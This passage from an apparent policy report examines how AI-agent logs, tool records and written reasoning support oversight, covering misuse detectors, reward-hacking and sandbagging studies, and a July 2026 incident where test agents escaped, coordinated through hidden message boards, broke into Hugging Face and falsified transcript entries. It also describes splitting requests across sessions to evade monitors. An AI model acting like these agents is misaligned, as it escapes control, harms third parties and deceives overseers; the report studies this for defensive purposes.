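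Gemma 4 also completed all the transcripts, writing the agent's messages and inventing the tool results. The ranking of the main configurations was similar on other companies' models, which makes it less likely that the results came from Gemma recognising its own writing. But unlike a real attacker, nobody in the transcripts was trying to fool the monitor.

### How more text can mislead a monitor

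The content-judging monitor failed on injected instructions because all of those transcripts contained a malicious instruction, including the harmless ones, where the agent ignored it. The monitor gave 63 per cent of the harmless transcripts the highest possible score. It would have appeared more accurate if the harmless transcripts had contained ordinary emails, but agents often ignore planted instructions. A monitor that raises an alarm each time does no more than a spam filter could, because it detects the malicious email and not whether the agent obeyed it.

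Refusals caused a similar error. Pramod and colleagues replaced the agent's first harmful step in harmful transcripts with a refusal. On most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these transcripts because of earlier steps. The content-judging monitor flagged over 80 per cent on nearly every model and typically scored the refusal itself 8 or 9 out of 10. When an agent refuses because the requests look like fraud, the monitor apparently treats the refusal as confirmation of fraud. A provider using this monitor would send people to human review after the model had already stopped them.

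A longer record also gives a monitor more chances to flag too early. On split requests, even the best configuration put its first flag inside the window only half the time, and nearly all the mistimed flags were early. The table's figures are generous because the researchers picked each threshold after seeing the results. When they set thresholds in advance on separate harmless transcripts, the average for the action-judging monitor with the full record fell from 43 to 26 per cent, below the 33 per cent for the one with only the current message.

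It is debatable whether early flags are errors. Of the 21 that the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or looking up a target. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was on a step that wasn't suspicious. A security team would want to know about most of these. A company that blocks sessions automatically should be more careful, because people also draft fake phishing emails for staff training.

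Selecting passages before scoring helps with some of this. In the method in the table's last row, one model call reads everything so far and copies out at least five quotations that bear on how suspicious the agent is. A second call gives the score based only on the user's first message and those quotations. Rauno Arike and colleagues, who devised the method, had found that monitors often do better when they see less. On Gemma 4, the method gave the best timing on split requests. On Qwen3.6, it caught only 86 per cent of those projects, compared with 95 per cent for the action-judging monitor that saw everything, so selection can also discard the evidence.

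Selection could reduce how much text a person reads, though not how much a program reads. A reviewer who received five quotations with each alarm could often dismiss the alarm without opening the transcript.

### Joining sessions and accounts

A user can defeat a session monitor by starting a new session for each request. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how well this works, using two harmful projects on nine models. When they put all the requests in one message, the models produced at least half of the harmful components in 18.7 per cent of runs. The share rose to 26 per cent when they sent the requests one by one in a single session, and to 37.4 per cent when they used a new session for each. Splitting the requests did not make two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, more vulnerable.

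Brown and colleagues found a larger effect with 50 hard biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1 per cent of them correctly when asked directly. A weaker model got about half right by splitting each question into harmless-looking parts, sending those to GPT-5 and combining the replies. The questions were multiple choice, so some of those answers were lucky guesses, but no other attack they tried on GPT-5 got above 19 per cent.

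They then tested whether a classifier could tell the parts of a dangerous question from the parts of an ordinary biology question. An off-the-shelf classifier reading one prompt at a time had an AUC of 0.60, and training it on examples of the attack raised this to 0.76. Next, they had the classifier keep each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, from any session, and gave those to a larger model to judge together. The larger model's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still weaken the method by sending many harmless prompts, which increased false positives.

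Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, stores a checklist for each user instead of their prompts. Experts first break a known kind of attack into components, such as a page that captures passwords and an email that links to it. After each session, a model reads the assistant's outputs and ticks any components they contain. It ignores what the user said, because users can lie about their purpose. Magnet flags a user once they have collected enough components of one attack.

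| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The user's 20 most suspicious messages, from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Checklist across all sessions | 75.0% | About 95% |

Joining sessions caught many attacks that were missed when each session was judged alone. However, the precision figures come from a balanced test set, and real traffic is far from balanced. Assuming half the test cases were harmful, the checklist's false-positive rate was nearly 4 per cent, about twice that of judging each session alone. The checklist also cannot detect an attack unless an expert has broken it down in advance.

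It also doesn't work if the user spreads the project over several accounts, as the companies that copied Claude did on a large scale. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details, device or network address, which are all metadata. A provider would then need metadata to decide which sessions belong together and text to understand what the user is doing across them. It would also have to store old sessions so that it could reread them when a new suspicion arises.

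### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case where both kinds of record were useful. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude.

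Anthropic did not publish its logs, but the signals it reported can be matched to layers of a log.

| Reported signal | Layer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of requests at peak, several a second | Request metadata | A program was sending them |
| Much more data going in than text coming out | Token counts | Claude was sorting through data, not explaining things to a person |
| Activity sustained over days | Request metadata | A long operation, not a quick test |
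| Claims to work for legitimate security firms | Conversation text | How the operators persuaded Claude to help |
| Small tasks that each looked legitimate | Conversation text and tool inputs | An attack, but only when read together |
| Targets' systems, harvested passwords, copied databases | Tool inputs and outputs | The victims and their losses |

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. That seems to describe metadata, though a series of classifier flags would also fit. The company also used the pace and volume of requests to estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work without human help.

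A security firm testing a client's systems could produce all of the metadata signals, so none of them shows a crime. The text was also misleading at first, because the operators gave the same story honest testers would. Anthropic responded by improving its cybersecurity classifiers and starting work on early detection of autonomous attacks.

The text was probably indispensable after detection. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, using Claude to analyse the records, and warned affected organisations. It could not have identified those organisations from request counts. In its reports during the campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so an investigator would have needed to check those reports against the tool outputs to learn what the group had taken.

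## What actions and written reasoning show about misaligned agents

A person who misuses a model can keep their purpose to themselves, but a model that breaks its instructions may write down its plan first. Reasoning models work through a task in text before they act, and in early tests they often wrote openly about cheating.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes reward hacking during the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Training rewarded the model for changing a piece of software so that the software passed a set of automatic tests. The model found two tricks that worked on nearly every task. One was to use the command `exit(0)`, which ended the program before all the tests had run. The other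 was to raise an error that made the testing software skip them.

The researchers used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for cheating. One version of the monitor received only the agent's tool calls and final outputs, while the other also received its written reasoning.

| | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, `exit(0)` | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipped tests | 80% | 97% |
| Recall, both tricks | 60% | 95% |
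| Precision, approximate | 81% | 77% |

The precision figures are rough because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating, while the researchers counted only these two tricks as correct.

The reasoning made a large difference, probably because it explained in plain English what the agent's code was for. In another case, the agent noted that a proper solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" a function so that it always reported success. The researchers identified the real cases with a simple text search for the two tricks, so the evidence was already in the code. GPT-4o often failed to recognise it, and a monitor that understood code better would have needed the reasoning less.

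In a second experiment, the team trained a less advanced model and penalised it whenever a monitor detected cheating in its reasoning. The model cheated less than one trained without the penalty but still cheated often, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. In a typical transcript, the model discussed sensible ways to fix the code, then edited a test so that it would pass. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning, even if this makes the model slower or less capable. An overseer who relies on reasoning therefore depends on how the developer trained the model, and logs do not record this.

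### What tool outputs add

Neither Baker and colleagues nor OpenAI in its later tests measured the value of tool outputs separately from that of tool calls, so it has to be judged from individual cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes several. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had the new model redo the last step of each with simulated tools, and ran a monitor on the results.

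In one task, a user asked the agent to add fake users to a test workspace. The agent was denied access through the normal route, so it created the accounts directly in the underlying database. In a list of tool calls, this could look like an ordinary change of method. The refusal, recorded in a tool output, shows that the agent was bypassing an access control. But an overseer might not need the full output to see this, because OpenTelemetry's default fields include the type of error when a call fails, and "access denied" followed by a database write is suspicious enough to investigate.

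In another task, the user wanted to know why notifications were arriving twice. The agent found a service's secret key in its settings and used the key to read Slack messages. Every call succeeded, so an error code would not help. The tool output shows where the key came from, and the conversation shows that nobody had given the agent permission to use it. But a log with those outputs would also contain the key and other people's messages. Tool outputs may be the hardest layer to decide about, since they can hold both the best evidence of what an agent did and the private material it accessed.

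### When reasoning is worth reading

Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI made a broader comparison in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), and OpenAI reused their tests on GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the addition changed the agent's answer. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps the agent took, or whether the agent cheated in its code. The monitor's score is the share of positive cases it recognises multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

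The monitor saw the reasoning alone, the actions alone (including tool outputs and the final answer), or both. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions. They also generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

This ranking depends on the kind of question the monitor has to answer. Several of these tests ask why a model gave an answer, and the answer alone rarely shows that. But when OpenAI instructed agents to carry out hidden sabotage, such as switching off monitoring, in a copy of its own systems, monitors that saw the actions did much better than those that saw only the reasoning. OpenAI concludes that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating by themselves.

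Written reasoning matters most when an innocent explanation fits the agent's actions equally well. In sandbagging, for example, a model deliberately does badly on a test, but a wrong answer looks the same whether the model was hiding its ability or didn't know the answer.

### A condition for reasoning to help

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put this in mathematical form. Let Y be the label the monitor has to judge, such as "deliberate" or "mistaken". Let X be what the monitor already has, and Z the reasoning. Reading Z can make the best possible monitor more accurate only if the conditional mutual information is above zero:

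I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z) > 0

H measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. The formula gives how much, on average, reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the label for a monitor that already knows X. In Anwar and colleagues' paper, X is the prompt, but the same condition holds if X also includes the agent's actions.

Suppose that in each of 100 sessions, an agent deletes a file it was told to keep. In some sessions it ignored the instruction, and in others it misunderstood which file was meant, but its actions are the same in both cases. The instruction appears in its written reasoning in 80 per cent of the sessions where it ignored the instruction and in 20 per cent of those where it misunderstood. How much the reasoning helps a reviewer tell the two cases apart depends on how common each one is.

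| | Even split | Disobedience is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ignored the instruction | 50 | 10 |
| Agent misunderstood it | 50 | 90 |
| Sessions whose reasoning mentions it | 40 + 10 | 8 + 18 |
| Best guesses correct without the reasoning | 50 | 90 |
| Best guesses correct with the reasoning | 80 | 90 |
| I(Y;Z\|X) | 0.28 bits | 0.10 bits |

With an even split, the reasoning raises the monitor's accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent. If the reasoning had mentioned the instruction equally often in both groups, the mutual information would be zero and accuracy would stay at 50 per cent. Anwar and colleagues prove that the gain in accuracy cannot exceed √(2I), where I is the mutual information in natural units (bits multiplied by 0.69). Here the limit is 62 percentage points, about twice the actual gain.

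When disobedience is rare, the mutual information is still positive but accuracy doesn't improve. Among the 26 sessions whose reasoning mentions the instruction, misunderstandings outnumber disobedience by 18 to 8, so "misunderstood" remains the best guess for every session. Positive mutual information is therefore necessary for better accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare harms, because it doesn't improve here even though a reviewer who opened only those 26 sessions would find 8 of the 10 disobedient agents.

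A real monitor can also fail to use information it has been given. According to Anwar and colleagues, it may fail to work out what the reasoning implies about the agent's output, or it may identify the output correctly but misjudge whether it counts as misbehaviour. They expect the second error to be the bigger problem with current models.

One of OpenAI's experiments fits that expectation. The company told models to do badly on a multiple-choice test about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor built to look for sandbagging read the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, and caught nearly 100 per cent of the questions Sol had deliberately got wrong. The first stage of OpenAI's general-purpose monitor examined the full transcripts and caught almost none.

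A weak monitor can also benefit from reasoning that contains no new information. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the code was enough evidence for anyone who could recognise the two tricks, but the reasoning still raised GPT-4o's recall by 35 points. So a company that wants to keep less text can sometimes detect as much with a better monitor on the actions, though this won't work for sandbagging.

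### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads both tool use and reasoning after a session ends, and passes suspicious cases to people. The monitor had reviewed tens of millions of interactions, according to AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. OpenAI said that the monitor covered 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic and that people reviewed the more serious alerts within 30 minutes.

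The monitor found agents that disguised commands by encoding them, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. It found no sabotage. It also found no sandbagging, though the later sandbagging tests suggest it could easily have missed some.

In another case, an automated process kept asking an agent for the time. After hundreds of requests, the agent began replying with orders to delete the user's login keys without asking first. Even with the full transcript, people disagreed about why it did this. OpenAI's researchers thought the agent was extremely confused, while others thought it was trying to make the questions stop.

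OpenAI admitted that under 0.1 per cent of the traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups, went unmonitored. The larger gap was that this percentage covered only coding by staff, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face came from agents that the system was not monitoring. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has said the system would probably have caught these agents had it been monitoring them. The monitor also read sessions only after they had ended, too late to stop them.

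By September, OpenAI had extended its internal monitoring to all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, including in training and evaluation, with alerts to staff who can stop the work. It also began monitoring customers' sessions whenever Astra uses tools. That monitor reads the user's input, the reasoning, the tool calls and the tool outputs, so monitoring that had covered the work of OpenAI's engineers now also covers the public's files and messages.

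In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a red-teaming exercise on OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which testers played the attacker. Davies and Bearman cite it as an example of exercises that found gaps in what monitors cover. They also cite METR's review, from the same month, of an Anthropic risk report for another weakness, which more text doesn't fix. Reasoning that makes excuses for an action can mislead a monitor, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

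### Reasoning that reveals less

GPT-6 Astra writes less before it acts than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor can learn from its reasoning. Most of the decrease comes from reasoning that is short or missing. When OpenAI compared the two models on reasoning of similar length, most of the difference disappeared.

Part of what remained was wording. On coding tasks with no honest solution, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the rule, while Astra often called it ordinary code reorganisation. On some health questions, Astra's answers shifted when the researchers added a patient's opinion, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the opinion. OpenAI doesn't think this kind of wording is necessarily deliberate.

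The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before release, and OpenAI published its results next to its own.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written reasoning, by estimated human working time (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeyed an instruction about how to write its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
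| Deliberate wrong answers caught from the reasoning, when told to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The first row is probably the most important, because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down can also plan simple misbehaviour that way. AISI warned that the figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. For the last two rows, OpenAI told the model what to do with its reasoning, so the results measure what the model can do, not how often it does it unprompted.

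However, in one test OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server and mentioned only that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack. A fairly simple rule might catch them too. A log can record the number of reasoning tokens without the text, so the rule could flag any long series of tool calls with no reasoning. But easy tasks also need little reasoning, so the rule would flag many of them as well.

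Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor. In some tests this was because Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them. In another, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less skilfully. The second kind of improvement is unreliable. Monitors that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

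OpenAI argues that Astra is nevertheless safer because it misbehaves less. In the 54,218 replayed tasks, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that drop could reflect poorer detection, since the monitor relies partly on the agent's reasoning and Astra's reasoning reveals less. Poorer detection is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the serious category consists mostly of acts such as deleting data or disabling monitoring, which leave traces in the tool calls.

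Other developers have reported smaller changes. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, but found its reasoning still legible and informative. After adjusting for length, DeepMind also found Argon no better at controlling its reasoning than an earlier Gemini model. Anthropic reported a slight increase in that ability for Claude Mythos 5.1.

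*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's December report on its tests of recent models, found that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to figures from the report given by the Chinese news site ifeng, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning, while the best earlier model tested could do this only for problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

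AISI also asked models to break out of a restricted environment, to test monitors that checked only actions. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs where it tried, compared with below 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, but the result suggests that monitoring actions may not make up for what the reasoning no longer reveals.

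### Whether the decline can be reversed

Nobody has established why Astra's reasoning became less informative. Press reports suggested that Astra uses a looped design, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Such a design passes each token through the same layers several times, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. It also found that Astra's control over its written reasoning increased along with its ability to complete tasks without it.

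Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the looping explanation on small open models. They gave a model the answer to a logic puzzle as if it were the user's guess, told it not to reveal what its answer was based on, and checked whether its reasoning revealed the guess. Doubling the number of loops lowered the score from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent. But most other kinds of task showed no such drop, and looped models were no harder to monitor overall than ordinary models of similar size. Looping may contribute to the decline, but it doesn't seem enough to explain it.

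Training may be able to make reasoning more informative again. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems with a built-in flaw that counted any negative answer as correct. When they also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor, it learned to write convincing reasoning and then give a negative number. An extra reward for reasoning that helps predict the output largely prevented this. They also found that reasoning can become misleading without any pressure on it, so a developer can't keep it informative just by leaving it alone. It isn't known whether the extra reward would work on a model as capable as Astra.

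### Publishing what the reasoning adds

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five measures of how well reasoning can be monitored. One, which they call uplift, is how much detection improves when a monitor can read the reasoning as well as the actions. Developers would report it separately for each kind of threat. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some version of it already, and it was the only one of the five that Davies and Bearman rated as fully disclosed at all three. But the companies use different tasks and scores, so nobody can compare their results.

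Uplift is close to the measure a company needs when deciding whether to store reasoning. If uplift is near zero for a kind of harm, the company has little reason to keep reasoning to detect that harm. Davies and Bearman make a similar point about research, arguing that developers should reconsider how much effort they put into preserving readable reasoning if uplift shrinks. But a published average could hide large differences between harms. Reasoning might add almost nothing when detecting that an agent deleted files, and still be the only evidence of sandbagging.

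Publication also doesn't oblige anyone to act. OpenAI reported Astra's decline in detail and released the model anyway. A company that builds on another developer's model may not receive the reasoning that the developer measured. AISI relied on summaries of Astra's reasoning from the ordinary customer interface, and up to 80 per cent of them were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

Shorter reasoning contains less personal data, but not necessarily in proportion to its length. In the booking session, the assistant might stop writing down why it ignored the woman's instruction about her work calendar. It would probably still write that the letter asks for a biopsy within two weeks, because it needs that fact to choose a date. The company would then store her medical details in a record that no longer explained what its agent had done.

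## Which records revealed the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had network alerts, service logs, tool calls and written reasoning from the same agents, so the incident shows what each kind of record could reveal.

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to attack a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network. Agents that should have been working alone used Artifactory to leave each other messages, then exploited flaws in it to reach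 the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into its production systems and copy private code and data.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. Most of them ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

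| Date | Record | What it showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Network traffic inside OpenAI | A port sweep | Traced it to the test and let the test run |
| 5 July | An outage, then Artifactory's accounts and settings | An intruder with administrator access | Rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security records | A break-in across several systems | Hugging Face shut the intruder out and disclosed the breach on 16 July |
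| 19 July | Identity-related API calls at OpenAI | Unusual use of Artifactory's permissions | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' stored files; names in Hugging Face's evidence | Both companies were investigating the same intruder | OpenAI told Hugging Face |

### The alerts before the breach

The day after agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, OpenAI's security tool detected a port sweep, which is a search across a network for machines that will accept a connection. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

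OpenAI used metadata to identify the right agents two weeks before the breach. More text would probably not have helped, because staff misjudged how serious the behaviour was. They may have thought a port sweep was normal in a hacking test, but OpenAI has not published their reasons.

On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory and it went down. After an alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised user, new plug-ins and changed settings. OpenAI took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. The leaders of this response did not know how significant the message board was, even though responders had identified it on 27 June. In late May, another team had seen an agent using a message board and agents getting forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

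Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and OpenAI's timeline lists no further alert until 19 July. Blocked requests did leave some traces. On 6 July the rebuilt Artifactory rejected three requests for outside addresses, and on 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent shortly before it found a way round them. An alert on every blocked request might have caught this, but agents often request things they aren't allowed to access, so such alerts could have produced many false alarms.

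### What Hugging Face's records showed

Hugging Face detected the break-in without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses a language model to sort its security data, and that several signals together revealed the compromise. The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which let it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The break-in began on a Saturday. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

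Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from reaching another company. Anyone who sends logs to an outside model for review risks exposing the credentials in them.

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it knew what the intruder had done on its systems but not which model was responsible. For weeks, the public learned more from Hugging Face's records than from OpenAI's. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's much shorter update. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not yet explained in detail how its agents had escaped from their test environment. Hugging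 Face's logs couldn't show this, because they began when the agents arrived.

### How OpenAI made the link

OpenAI's alerts never caught the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual identity-related API calls (requests about who may do what in a computer system). The agents that set off this alert were attacking OpenAI's research network, and Hugging Face had shut the intruder out six days earlier.

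The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of the machine Artifactory ran on. The alert was correct, but it gave limited protection because staff took hours to act on it.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside storage service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same storage account. The two companies therefore needed only a little content and a little metadata to connect their findings. They could even have matched the credentials by comparing hashes, since a long random credential, unlike a phrase like "oncology referral", is practically impossible to guess.

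### The reasoning that nobody was monitoring

OpenAI already ran reasoning monitors on its staff's coding sessions and many training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

Agents reached the internet just over three days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, so a monitor could have missed the first two days and still flagged the activity before the extraction. The agents' reasoning was also unusually explicit. One agent described its use of a leaked credential against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to get the solution.

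But this is OpenAI's claim about how its own monitor would have handled an incident the company had already investigated. OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour involved. It does not report how the monitor would have done without that tuning, or how many other alerts it would have raised. The tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and cheating is common in such tests. A monitor that paged staff about every cheating agent would also have caught this incident, but staff might soon have stopped taking the pages seriously. A better test would be for outsiders to run the June version of the monitor on these transcripts, mixed with ordinary ones.

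The message boards also first appeared during training, in May. OpenAI monitored many training runs at the time, but has not said whether it monitored the ones where the boards appeared. If it did, either the monitor missed the behaviour or nobody acted on what it found.

Paging someone earlier would have helped only if that person had stopped the test, which staff declined to do on 27 June. OpenAI has since changed the rule, and the change may matter as much as the monitor. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

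Reading the agent's reasoning may not have been necessary to raise an alarm. OpenAI has another tool that checks an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the incident, OpenAI found that this tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript, though that result is also retrospective.

### What outsiders learned from the transcripts

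The transcripts were most useful after the intrusion. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 of them. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

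The agents' recorded reasoning changed the explanation for the break-in. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most of the agents could already work out the secret strings, but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and network logs could not have revealed that the agents believed it did.

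The transcripts also showed that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the first transcripts OpenAI gave them, about 285 chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The researchers did not discover until their third visit that agents had falsified entries. By then OpenAI had supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the message board's address. A company that kept only suspicious-looking transcripts could easily have lost this evidence.

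Even the final set contained only a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board. Some records had disappeared when the agents' computing environments reset, and others ended early. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the researchers estimated when they happened from moments when an agent saw the time. In their checks the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Exact times can help to identify a person, as in the earlier example of the colleague, but recording them in an internal test would not have reduced anyone's privacy.

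Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

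### False entries in the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, or at least 96, some recorded tool calls or outputs did not match what had happened. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, and they saw no agent succeed in changing an earlier entry, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see.

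These statements appear to conflict, since the researchers were reading transcripts from OpenAI. But OpenAI's graders and monitors may use a different record, or OpenAI may mean only that no agent edited a log after the software wrote it. Neither report settles this, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they finished theirs.

The agents seem to have wanted to fool an automated scorer they imagined, not human investigators. They discussed the falsification openly in their reasoning, and an agent that wanted to deceive people would presumably have disguised that reasoning.

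Some agents edited log files on their own machines. This did not change the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those by a different route. A transcript recorded this way can still be false, because the logging software writes down whatever the agent's machine reports, and an agent that controls the machine can control what it reports.

For that reason, an overseer also needs a record from a system the agent can't reach, such as the gateway that carries all network traffic. If an agent's transcript shows ten minutes of listing files, but the gateway's log shows a two-gigabyte upload to an unfamiliar address, the overseer would know that something was wrong even if the gateway stored none of the content. Hugging Face's log was also independent in this way, because it recorded what the agents did there regardless of what their transcripts contained.

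This protection fails if the agent can get into the second system too. On 19 July, agents read secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents had also gained administrator access to the machines running Artifactory before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out. A safer design would let the agents' machines add log entries but never change or delete them, and keep the keys to the log in a separate environment.

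### Messages in a metadata field

When the agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July, they wrote their messages as directory names in Artifactory. They shared files the same way, splitting about 6,000 files across more than a million names. Companies usually count directory names as metadata, so a company that kept "only metadata" could have stored the agents' whole conversation without realising it. A company that stripped file paths from its logs, as Claude Code does by default, could have lost the conversation.

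Counting the directories that agents created might have exposed the board without anyone reading its messages. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. These agents needed Artifactory only to fetch software, so an alert on that count would probably have gone off that night.

OpenAI could have monitored every word of these tests with very little loss of privacy, because the prompts were test questions and no customers were involved. It was monitoring its staff's coding sessions, which contain people's own requests, but not the tests. The test logs began to include outsiders' private information once the agents had reached the internet, where they found other people's leaked credentials and shared them on the message board. After the break-in, the logs also included Hugging Face's own credentials and private data.

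## What stored transcripts cost in privacy

Ordinary people's transcripts are far more personal than those of a hacking test. Keeping them can harm people even if whoever stores them never misuses them on purpose. A thief may copy the log, a model may infer more from it than users meant to reveal, and users may hold back once they know it exists. Researchers have measured quite well what chats contain, but they know much less about how logging changes what people write.

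### What people tell chatbots

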